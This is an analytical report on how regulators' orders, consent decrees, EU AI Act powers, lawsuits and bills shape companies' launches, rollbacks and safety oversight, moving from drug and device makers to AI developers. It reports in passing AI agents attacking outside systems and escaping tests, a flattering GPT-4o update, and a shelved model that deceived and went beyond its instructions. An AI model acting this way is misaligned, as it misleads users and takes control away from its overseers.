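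*Citing Consent Decree, Ranbaxy Withdraws Dozens of Generic Drug Registrations* (Gaffney, 2012) reports that by August 2012 the FDA had withdrawn 27 generic drug applications at Ranbaxy's request. For the first 90 days, the decree let Ranbaxy withdraw an affected application and avoid an audit if it promised never to apply for that drug again. Some of the drugs may not have been worth the cost of an audit, so the withdrawals don't show that all 27 applications contained false data.

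### Toansa: testing until it passes

On 5 January 2014, almost two years after the decree, FDA inspectors arrived at Ranbaxy's plant in Toansa, Punjab. GaBI Online's *FDA issues Ranbaxy with Form 483 for violations at Toansa plant* (2014) reports that the plant made 70 to 75 per cent of the company's active ingredients, the substances that give medicines their effect.

When a material failed a test, staff tested it again until it passed and did not report the failure. The Hindu, which obtained the inspection report, says staff also overwrote the computer files that held the original results. Inspectors reviewed five months of data and found so many cases that they could not count them. They asked staff to keep two vials in the quality control laboratory, but the vials were gone when the inspectors returned, and nobody could establish what had been in them.

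A second test is sometimes legitimate, because a laboratory can make mistakes. But suppose each test has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly passing a bad batch. If staff can repeat the test up to five times and keep only the pass, the chance rises to 67 per cent. The final record looks the same whether staff ran one test or five, so the inspectors needed the deleted attempts as well as the results. An outside assessor at an AI company would likewise need the full test logs.

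The FDA banned the Toansa plant from supplying the US market on 23 January, 12 days after the inspection ended. Fierce Pharma's *FDA prohibits Ranbaxy's Toansa, India facility from producing and distributing drugs* reports that the ban also stopped Ranbaxy's New Jersey factory from using Toansa's ingredients in drugs for American patients.

The decree had not prevented this partly because Toansa was largely outside it. The manufacturing terms applied to Paonta Sahib and Dewas, and to other plants only once the FDA added them. No outside expert had to certify Toansa, and the daily damages did not generally apply there. The data officer had to audit applications that used Toansa's data, but that is different from checking the tests on everyday production.

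The decree may have increased the pressure on Toansa. Ranbaxy could no longer use two of its plants for US production, and in September 2013 the FDA added a third, at Mohali, so a failed batch at a remaining plant would have hurt the company more. This is an inference, and the retesting may have started long before the decree.

The quality unit's veto gave no protection either, because anyone who overwrites a failed result in effect approves the batch before a reviewer opens the file. The vials disappeared from the quality control laboratory, so some of the people responsible for catching bad batches may have been helping to hide them.

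European officials announced in June 2014 that they had found no serious issues at Toansa, according to *As EMA Gives Ranbaxy Facility Banned by FDA the All-Clear* (Gaffney, 2014). That is a reason to doubt that the plant's ingredients were dangerous, but a weaker reason to doubt the concealment, because an ingredient can be good even when its test record is false.

### Mohali: back in business and in trouble again

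Mohali is a better test of the decree because the FDA had put the plant under the decree's manufacturing terms. The agency allowed production there to resume in March 2017, three and a half years after the ban. By then Ranbaxy belonged to Sun Pharma, another Indian company, which had completed the purchase in March 2015 and inherited the decree.

Inspectors returned in August 2022 and again found significant violations. The FDA's *Consent Decree Correspondence / Non-Compliance Letter* (2023) describes an employee who recorded taking water samples when door badge records showed that person in another building. Some batches of clonazepam, a sedative, contained traces of clozapine, an antipsychotic that the plant had made on the same equipment.

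The reporting line had worked, but the investigation that followed was not thorough enough. In January 2020 the data officer received a report of two cases of backdated records, interviewed the accused employees, assessed the effect on the drug and arranged training. The FDA judged this inadequate because the officer had not interviewed several of the reviewers or established how widespread the backdating was.

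The power to reject batches also stopped defective drugs, but it did not ensure that anyone fixed the cause. Between January 2020 and July 2022, Sun rejected 17 batches of ranolazine, a heart medicine, because the tablets had failed tests of how they dissolved. Those tablets never reached patients, but the plant kept using a process that repeatedly produced failures, and the changes it made in September 2021 did not appear to solve the problem.

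In May 2023, more than 11 years after the decree began, the FDA stopped letting Sun decide alone whether to ship Mohali's drugs to the United States. Sun had to hire an outside expert to monitor the manufacture and testing of every drug Mohali made for that market. For at least 12 months, Sun could not ship a batch there until the expert and a company employee had both signed a certificate and Sun had sent it to the FDA.

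### Philips and the crumbling foam

Philips Respironics, the American business in the second case, makes machines that push air through a mask to keep a sleeper's airway open. In June 2021 Philips recalled sleep machines and ventilators because their sound-dampening foam could break down, and users might inhale or swallow the pieces or breathe in chemicals. The recall covered 15 million devices worldwide, according to the FDA's *Federal Court Enters Consent Decree Against Philips Respironics Following Recall*.

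The company had received warnings well before the recall. According to Darroch (2026), in *Philips settles sleep apnoea case with US regulators for €288m*, Philips suppressed customers' complaints and reports about the foam for five years. The government's complaint alleged more narrowly that Philips had not given the FDA required information about corrections it made to devices. The settlement left these allegations untested. Shareholders argued that executives had responded too late and demanded an investigation into the company's disclosures and management, but a Dutch court rejected the demand in October 2026, according to Reuters' *Philips wins Dutch court battle with shareholders over recall* (2026).

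Talks about a decree began in July 2022, according to Philips (2024), and the resulting court order came 34 months after the recall. It barred Philips from making and selling most new sleep machines at its Respironics plants in Pennsylvania and California until it had repaired, replaced or refunded recalled devices and complied with manufacturing and reporting rules. As with Ranbaxy, sales could resume only after written notice from the FDA.

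The decree addressed two risks that a sales ban alone would not have. Philips was replacing the old foam with silicone foam, which might have had its own problems, so an independent expert had to check whether the company's tests could detect them. Philips might also have preferred to sell repaired models abroad while American patients waited. It could generally export those models only if it had already served the registered US patients who needed them, was meeting its repair deadlines and held enough stock for a year of US demand.

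In early 2023, before the order, Philips gave its chief patient safety and quality officer a seat on the executive committee, which brought the job closer to the chief executive. The recall could explain that change, and so could the talks with the government, which had begun about half a year earlier. The FDA's announcement describes outside experts and FDA approval, but it doesn't describe an employee who could block sales the way Ranbaxy's data officer could block applications. It does list chief executive Roy Jakobs as a defendant, which gives him a personal reason to want to hear about problems early.

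Philips could afford the ban. Respironics had global sales of about €1 billion in 2023, according to MedTech Dive, and Philips could still service machines in use, supply parts and sell abroad. It told investors that its financial outlook up to 2025 already allowed for the decree. Other costs were larger or more visible. Philips agreed to pay users €1.1 billion without admitting liability, and in November 2026 it announced an agreement in principle to pay the Justice Department €288 million. Its profit for that quarter fell from €187 million to €28 million, partly because of the settlement.

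### The long way back

| Plant or product | Ban under the decree | Permission to resume |
|---|---|---|
| Ranbaxy, Paonta Sahib and Dewas | January 2012 | None listed by May 2023 |
| Ranbaxy, Mohali | September 2013 | March 2017 |
| Ranbaxy, Toansa | January 2014 | None listed by May 2023 |
| Philips, most new US sleep machines | April 2024 | None reported in coverage of the November 2026 settlement |

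The Ranbaxy dates come from the FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma*, which may not list every letter. Philips expected from the start to sell no new sleep machines in the United States for the next few years, as Brusco (2024) reported in January 2024.

ChatGPT in Italy and Fable 5 were both available again within a month. OpenAI and Anthropic could meet most of their conditions with new notices, forms or filters, and the authorities largely relied on what the companies told them. The government had caught Ranbaxy lying about its tests, so outside experts had to inspect plants and audit years of data. Philips had to repair or replace millions of machines.

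The threat of losing years of sales is a much stronger reason to obey than paying $15,000 a day, but it also gives staff at a plant that is still open more reason to hide a failed test. The FDA can keep a ban in place for years only if patients can do without the product. It reserved the right to relax the Toansa order if an essential drug ran short, and it let Philips keep making certain devices the agency considered medically necessary. It had more freedom with ordinary sleep machines because it believed other manufacturers could meet the demand.

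## Powers not yet used: the EU AI Act, Florida's motion and US bills

The FDA can keep a product off the American market for years, and companies take the threat seriously because the agency has done it before. The European Commission gained the power to seek the withdrawal or recall of an AI model on 2 August 2026 and had not publicly used it by early December. In the United States, Florida and four non-profit groups have asked judges to stop AI companies from developing more capable models, and members of Congress have proposed penalties for releasing untested ones. None of these efforts has produced an order, but a company might still prepare for one.

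### How the EU can have a model withdrawn

The EU's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Its strictest duties apply to the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing a "systemic risk". The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office, usually in this order:

1. Staff talk to the company informally. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these technical compliance dialogues as the office's "first tool of choice".
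2. Under Article 91, the office demands information, such as technical documents, summaries of training data and reports on the model.
3. Under Article 92, its staff or independent experts evaluate the model themselves.
4. Under Article 93, the Commission requests the company to obey the rules, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. Under Article 101, it fines the company up to 3 per cent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

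When the European Commission evaluates a model, its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets it demand the source code, the weights and the computers that run the model. The evaluators can have every level of access that employees have, and more if they need it. The Commission can also tell the company to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, which makes it harder for the company to learn what they are looking for.

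Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request that a company mitigate a systemic risk or restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a company that refuses can be fined. Oddly, the wording is stricter for mitigation than for a recall. The Commission can request mitigation only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", while a restriction, withdrawal or recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect strong evidence for a recall, because EU law requires official measures to be proportionate.

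A company can also volunteer to reduce the risk. If the Commission accepts the offer, it can make the company's promises binding and close the case. Anthropic returned to the market with Fable 5 after a similar exchange, but its promises appeared in a letter that cited no such procedure.

The most important power for a launch may be the Commission's power, under the August regulation, to order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this if it sees an urgent danger to health, safety or another public interest, and it needs only evidence that appears at first sight to show a breach. These measures expressly include preventing a model from reaching the market, so the Commission could stop a European launch before anyone had used the model.

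A company might challenge this power in court because Article 93 does not mention interim measures, and the Commission added them in a regulation it adopted itself. Covington made a similar objection to the rules on fining drug companies, and the EU rewrote those rules after the Roche case.

### A fine without a daily penalty

Under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms, the Commission can charge a large platform up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day it disobeys. The AI Act gives the Commission no such power over model providers. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" once, in a sentence about how to set the amount, but no provision sets a rate or lets the Commission impose one. The phrase appears to have been carried over from another law.

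For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum AI Act fine would be €600 million. A daily penalty at the top rate for platforms would be about €2.7 million and would take 219 days to reach the same sum. But the company would owe money within the first week, and the total would keep growing after day 219. The Commission must consider how long a breach lasted when it sets an AI Act fine, so delay can make the fine larger, but never more than 3 per cent of turnover.

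Suppose the same company makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, or €4 billion a year, and the Commission tells it to withdraw its only model. If more than 15 per cent of those sales is profit, the company would earn more by defying the Commission for a year than it would lose to the maximum fine. Open defiance is still unlikely, because the Commission could open another case and many European businesses would avoid a model that it had asked the developer to withdraw. Slow compliance is a more realistic danger, because the company would owe nothing extra for each day it delayed.

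Fining a company also takes time. The company has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, its outside advisers can inspect the file, and it can then go to court. Article 101 sets the same maximum fine, 3 per cent, for ignoring an information request or refusing access to a model as for any other breach, so a company cannot lower its maximum fine by refusing an evaluation instead of failing one. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) incorrectly gives a maximum of 1 per cent for ignoring a request or refusing access.

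### Three months of questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. They went to more than 30 companies and are a preliminary step before any formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

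On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission about the incidents in which OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised the possibility of a recall over particular incidents.

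In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents. According to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had first looked at documents the two companies supplied voluntarily and found them insufficient. In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

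The answers are not public, though they would be excellent evidence of what companies change internally under pressure from a regulator. There are also no public reports of an evaluation, an Article 93 request or a fine.

Bot Mutiny notes that legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents, which is one obstacle to using it. Much of the Act concerns models on the EU market, whereas OpenAI's agents were in an internal test when they broke into Hugging Face. Another obstacle is staffing, since the AI Office had little more than one AI safety worker for each company that received questions in August. Before the powers took effect, Virkkunen said that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

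### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act's duties are broad, so the Commission endorsed a voluntary Code of Practice that describes one way to meet them. Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories and names Meta as the most prominent company that had not signed by May. The Code's chapter on safety and security comes closer than the Act to specifying how a company should organise a release.

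Signatories decide before a launch whether the systemic risk is acceptable. If it is not, they must hold the model back, restrict it, withdraw it or reduce the risk. The company makes this judgment itself, as it does under its own safety policy, but the Commission can now ask to see its reasoning.

Signatories to the Code are also expected to assign responsibility by name or position. A board committee or similar body oversees the risks, and particular executives manage them. At least one executive who monitors the work must not also be in charge of research or product development, so that this person doesn't have to judge their own launch. The Code doesn't give that executive a veto, so it provides less authority over safety than the Ranbaxy decree.

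Its deadlines for a first report on a serious incident depend on the harm:

| Harm | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. A drug company's 15 days start earlier, when anyone working for it receives a report that names a suspect medicine. The difference matters because an AI company may not recognise its own model. Hugging Face stopped the July intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to Perez. Under the Code, those four days would not count towards the period. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the breach under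 the Act.

The Code's protection for staff is softer. It tells signatories to promote a healthy attitude to risk, and its examples include not retaliating against workers who take well-founded concerns to the authorities and reminding staff every year how the company protects them. Employees can also report directly to the AI Office through its whistleblower tool.

### Florida's request for an injunction

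Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The lawsuit accuses the company of releasing ChatGPT without proper safeguards and misrepresenting its safety. It seeks up to $10,000 for each violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The total would depend on how a court counts violations. If it counted one violation for each of 100,000 children, the maximum would be $1 billion.

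OpenAI moved Florida's case to federal court, arguing that it raised federal questions because the complaint cites the federal children's online privacy law. Florida objected that all its claims rested on state law, as WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) reports. The federal judge agreed that the court had no jurisdiction and sent the case back to state court, according to Mealey's' *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). By then it was September, and no judge had considered whether ChatGPT was safe. By contrast, Offlimits obtained an order against Grok in Amsterdam 35 days after applying for a hearing.

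On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, lists what Florida wants the judge to order:

- OpenAI must not develop new models without independent safety guardrails.
- It must keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, and must not collect data from children under 13 without a parent's consent.
- It must stop misrepresenting how safe, reliable and accurate ChatGPT is.
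- ChatGPT must stop using human-like features such as the first person, and must not prolong conversations to keep people engaged.

The first demand is very different from the rest because its effects couldn't be confined to Florida. OpenAI could run a restricted version of ChatGPT for users in the state, as it did with age checks in Italy. But a limit on developing models would apply everywhere, so a county judge would in effect be deciding what OpenAI may build in California. OpenAI's lawyers would almost certainly object.

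"Independent safety guardrails" would also need a definition. Ranbaxy's outside expert could check each plant against published manufacturing rules, but no comparable rules exist for training an AI model. A judge could name an outside evaluator, but would have to decide what the evaluator should test and what result is good enough.

As evidence, Florida cites the Hugging Face breach, attempts to hack US government websites and an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Walker and Lotz (2026) point out in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* that most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm. Still, the number of incidents shows that unwanted behaviour is common.

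Florida also uses OpenAI's own statements to support its motion. The company's leaders have publicly backed slowing AI development, and Florida writes that they "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". OpenAI replied that it would work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". The distinction between rules for the industry and rules for one company is fair, and it is similar to Anthropic's reason for no longer promising to pause on its own. No hearing or ruling on the motion had been reported by early December.

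### What a judge weighs

A judge who considers a preliminary injunction has to act before knowing who is right. Courts in different countries use slightly different tests, but they generally ask how strong the claim looks, whether money could repair the harm later, which side would suffer more from a mistake, and what the order would do to the public. In 1986 Richard Posner, an American judge, expressed the core of this as a formula. Let P be the chance that the claimant wins at trial, H the lasting harm to the claimant if the judge wrongly refuses the order, and D the harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it. The judge should grant the order if

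P × H > (1 − P) × D

Suppose H is $10 million and D is $6 million. If the claimant has a 30 per cent chance of winning, the expected harm is $3 million from refusing the order and $4.2 million from granting it, so the judge should refuse. At 40 per cent, the figures are $4 million and $3.6 million, so the judge should grant it. Judges rarely have such numbers, but the formula shows why a claimant with a weak case can still get an order if the harm from refusing it is severe enough.

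The Delhi High Court considered similar questions in July 2026, when the news agency ANI asked it to restrain OpenAI from using its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT. Justice Amit Bansal refused because he provisionally thought the training was fair dealing under Indian copyright law, which made P low. He also found that an injunction would be "detrimental to the growth of AI", especially to models under development in India, and would hurt millions of Indian users, many of whom use ChatGPT for free. Thyagarajan notes in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that the ruling does not mean licences are never necessary.

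The Delhi ruling only partly helps OpenAI in Florida. ANI wanted payment for its articles, which a court can award later, but a court cannot undo harm to a child or a cyberattack. Users would also lose less in Florida, because a ban on developing new models would leave everyone with the ChatGPT they already have, and the demand about minors affects one group in one state. However, the argument about economic growth is stronger against Florida's first demand than it was against ANI, because that demand directly targets future models.

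The Amsterdam judge had an easier decision than either court. Offlimits asked for an end to images that nobody has a right to make, so even a mistaken order would have taken little from Grok's owners that a court would want to protect.

### The suit against five developers

On 12 November, four non-profit groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want a judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable AI systems, and from letting AI direct research into such systems on its own, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). As of 13 November, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

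The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. Private claimants can sue under it only if they have lost money or property, so the groups must first show that AI development caused them such a loss. If they can't, the judge may never consider safety.

Their argument about harm relies heavily on the companies' own statements. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Harm on that scale makes H so large in Posner's formula that P hardly matters.

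But H should include only the harm the order would prevent. Amodei estimated the risk from AI in general, including models from companies the groups have not sued. An order from a San Francisco judge would not bind developers in China, and the five defendants might move some of their research abroad. Suing all five at once does answer part of OpenAI's objection in Florida, since no defendant would gain on the other four.

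The complaint could also make companies more careful about what they publish. Anthropic had to warn its investors about serious risks, but executives don't have to publish estimates of how likely a catastrophe is.

### The bills

Existing state AI laws require companies to report, assess or disclose risks, but Perez finds that none of them gives anyone the power to halt a system. California nearly went further in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. Before training began, developers of the largest models would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" of training and of every copy of the model under their control, though not of copies that other people had downloaded. They would also have had to write down when they would use the shutdown and consider whether a sudden stop might disrupt critical infrastructure.

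Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by the risks of their use. The Hugging Face breach points to another gap, since a shutdown mechanism would not have helped OpenAI during the four days when it did not know that the attackers were its own agents.

US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them. Companies that deployed without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day, with no cap. That minimum is more than eight times the Amsterdam penalty for each Grok company, but it would still be less than 4 per cent of the daily revenue of SpaceX's AI business. The bill's ban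 on deployment would probably worry managers more, as the FDA's sales bans did at Ranbaxy.

The AI Kill Switch Act followed in July 2026. Perez objects to the idea of a kill switch because it does not settle who may use it, what evidence they need, how the company can contest the decision or who is responsible for a wrongful stop. People may also fail to use even a simple stop button. When a man's shirt caught in an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026, nobody pressed the marked stop button for more than twenty minutes, and he died ten days later.

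Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. The bill would require the government to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it. This would give a company the hearing that Anthropic did not get in June. But imminence would be hard to prove for an unreleased model, because officials might have good evidence that it could help to make a weapon and still be unable to say that anyone was about to use it that way. They would also depend on the company for much of their evidence.

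None of these federal bills had become law by early December.

### Signs of preparation

Each measure would require something different inside the company. The last column gives the closest equivalent that companies are publicly known to have.

| Measure | What the company would need | Closest known capacity |
|---|---|---|
| EU evaluation | A secure way to give outsiders the weights and full employee access | OpenAI's embedded outside assessors, whose access is narrower |
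| EU withdrawal | A way to remove a model from 27 countries and move customers to another | OpenAI's block of Italy in 2023 |
| Florida's motion | Reliable age checks, and outside approval before development | OpenAI's age checks in Italy and its outside assessors |
| Non-profits' suit | A measure of "more capable", and control over AI systems that do research | Voluntary training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic |
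| SB 1047 | A fast stop for training and all copies under its control | OpenAI's 35-second stop in its research systems |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | A finished model ready for government tests before launch | Voluntary tests by the Commerce Department's CAISI |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Test records and staff ready for an urgent hearing | None made public |

Most of these capacities have another explanation. Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, and Altman then committed OpenAI to them on 12 September, 16 days before Florida filed its motion. OpenAI announced the 35-second stop after its agents had escaped from a test, more than two years after Newsom's veto. The government's testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024, a year before the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

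Companies have prepared most clearly for the EU, whose law already applies. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers its EU duties, about two months before the Commission's powers took effect. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises providers to decide in advance who will be responsible for a formal request, who must be told about it and who will check the answer for accuracy. A company that followed this advice would avoid the kind of confusion that arose over Cruise's crash reports. It would still have to decide who can take a model off the European market, and no major developer has said publicly who that would be.

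## What the orders changed in launches, rollbacks and safety authority

The European Commission has not yet ordered anyone to withdraw an AI model, so the best guide to the effects of such an order is how companies responded in earlier cases. In the table below, a change is "documented" if an official record or the product itself shows it, "announced" if the company is the only source, and "inferred" if the only evidence is that it fits the timing or the company's incentives. A duty written into an order counts as documented, even without published proof that the company complied.

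| Case | Type of order | Cost per day | Time to comply | Internal change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, Netherlands | Injunction | €100,000 per company, up to €10 million each | Not public | More reason to keep test records | Inferred |
| Fable 5, US | Export-control order | No daily sum; fines per violation and possible prison | Under 5 hours | New classifier; earlier government tests of future models | Classifier documented, the rest announced |
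| ChatGPT, Italy | Data protection ban | No daily sum; loss of Italian users | Hours to block, 29 days to return | Objection form for non-users; age checks | Documented |
| Meta, Brazil | Ban on training | About $9,000 | Over a week to confirm, 59 days until the ban ended | 30 days' notice before training; easier objections | Documented |
| Cruise | Permit suspension | No daily sum; loss of driverless service | At once in California | Chief safety officer; new checks on crash reports | Appointment documented, the rest announced |
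| General Motors | Demand for answers, then consent order | $7,000 | Incomplete after 63 days | Recall meetings even when the cause is unknown | Documented as a duty |
| Takata | Demand for answers, then consent orders | $14,000 | Up to 87 days | Outside monitor; safety officer reporting to the board | Documented as a duty |
| Roche | Demand for corrections, then EU penalty procedure | None charged | Unfinished after 20 months | Backlog assessed; safety system improved | Backlog documented, the rest announced |
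| Ranbaxy | Consent decree | $15,000 per plant violation, plus lost sales | 3½ years at one plant | Data officer who can block drug applications | Documented |
| Philips | Consent decree | Lost sales | Unfinished after 31 months | Safety officer on the executive committee | Appointment documented, link to the decree inferred |

A higher daily penalty did not bring faster compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic faced no fixed daily sum and cut off their users within hours, while GM was still answering questions after nine weeks of fines. This is probably mainly because a company can switch off a hosted model much faster than it can search a decade of records or repair millions of machines.

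The evidence is strongest where an outsider had the right to inspect the company. FDA inspectors could check what Ranbaxy's data officer had done, and the Italian authority recorded each change OpenAI made. The Amsterdam judge gave no one a comparable right to inspect xAI.

### Which orders add a lasting test

Many delays don't lead to new tests. The US government requested a limited release of GPT-5.6, which ended after 13 days when the model became available to the public. Brazil's ban delayed Meta's training by about three months and led to better notices, but not to a new test of what the model can do.

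An order is more likely to add a lasting test if it covers products the company hasn't made yet. Ranbaxy's data officer had to approve every later drug application, not only the suspect ones. Anthropic accepted a narrower duty of this kind in a US copyright case brought by music publishers. In an agreement the judge approved in January 2025, it promised to keep its filters against reproducing song lyrics and apply similar ones to new models.

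The Amsterdam injunction could have a similar effect, although it doesn't mention tests. It bans certain images whichever version of Grok makes them, so any update could put xAI in breach. Testing each update would be wise, but the judge left that decision to xAI.

Cost largely determines whether a test spreads beyond one country. OpenAI kept its age checks to Italy, probably because of their cost. Anthropic put its new classifier on Fable 5 everywhere. The government was concerned about a flaw in the model's safeguards that would have remained dangerous if Anthropic had fixed it only for some users.

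Making a company's own rules legally enforceable can also weaken them. California's AI safety law, SB 53, penalises developers that break the safety frameworks they publish to comply with it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, compared OpenAI's SB 53 framework with its older Preparedness Framework. The older framework commits OpenAI to working with outsiders on evaluations and on attempts to break its safeguards, while the newer one says OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". The older framework also applies to models that OpenAI uses only internally, while the newer one mostly concerns models it releases.

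OpenAI has kept both documents, so its stricter promises still stand, but the coalition's comparison suggests that the company promised less where it could be penalised. That would be ordinary legal caution, but it also means that companies may promise less if a regulator enforces only what they volunteer.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is trying to hold OpenAI to more than its legal framework. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, about the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. It also says OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. These are one side's allegations. If a court accepted the argument about misleading statements, it would be riskier for companies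 to ignore their published launch rules, but also to publish detailed ones.

### Ways to restrict a released model

Switching a model off is only one form of rollback. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out a range of restrictions that a developer could combine to suit the danger. Authorities have required several of these restrictions since the paper was written in September 2023. For example, a US court order of February 2024, described by Perez, barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops for five years.

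| Restriction | What the developer can do | Later example |
|---|---|---|
| By user | Block certain people, or admit only approved ones | Mythos 5 returns for approved US organisations |
| By frequency | Limit prompts per hour or the number of users | None in the cases compared above |
| By capability | Filter answers, shorten the text a model can handle, or stop customers retraining it | New classifier on Fable 5 |
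| By use | Ban high-stakes uses, or cut the model off from the web and other tools | Rite Aid's ban on face recognition |
| Shutdown | Remove the model from the market, cut its power, delete it, or keep it off until an independent review | Fable 5's 18 days offline; the order to delete Everalbum's models |

Limiting how often each account can prompt a chatbot is useful when the danger comes from volume. If a network of fake accounts uses the chatbot to write propaganda, cutting each account from 1,000 prompts an hour to 20 removes 98 per cent of the network's capacity. Most ordinary users would hardly notice the limit. It would do little to stop someone who needs only one correct answer about a weapon.

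O'Brien and colleagues recommended that developers decide in advance who can order a restriction, what should trigger it and which older system customers can fall back on. They also suggested putting one team in charge of the whole process and writing the possibility of a restriction into customers' contracts. Anthropic had a fallback in June 2026, because Opus 4.8 was still running. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has publicly named the person who can order a withdrawal.

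The paper also gave reasons to expect companies to become slower to withdraw models. Microsoft removed its Tay chatbot after 16 hours, and Meta removed its science model Galactica after three days, when few businesses relied on either. A company with thousands of customers who depend on a model has more to lose by withdrawing it. Anthropic's conduct partly fits that prediction. It kept Fable 5 running while officials objected, then removed it within hours of a written order. The order had more effect on Anthropic's decision to remove the model than on the engineering involved.

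### A rollback without an order

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, although no authority had told it to. The update made ChatGPT flatter people and could also make it encourage their anger or impulsive plans. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was behaving badly, and that night changed the model's standing instructions as a quick fix. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

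OpenAI's model replacement took longer than Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5, but hundreds of millions of people were using OpenAI's service at the time. The instruction change reduced the harm sooner, and a filter can do the same while engineers prepare a better fix.

OpenAI published an unusually frank account of its mistake. The update had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and released the update anyway.

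It then announced several changes to launch approval:

- Staff would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, using testers' judgments as well as scores.
- Problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality could block a launch, even if the evidence was not a precise measurement and users liked the model.
- OpenAI would add tests for flattery and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its general release.

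These changes come closer to a launch gate than anything xAI is known to have adopted after the Amsterdam ruling. But OpenAI only announced them, and could drop them without anyone's approval.

A later decision suggests that at least one of them lasted. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned October release (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back. OpenAI had said that deception could block a launch. The cancellation became public on 28 September, the day Florida asked a judge to restrict OpenAI's development of new models, so Florida's motion is unlikely to have caused it. But OpenAI was already facing lawsuits and questions from regulators, and Jain's explanation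 doesn't rule out their influence.

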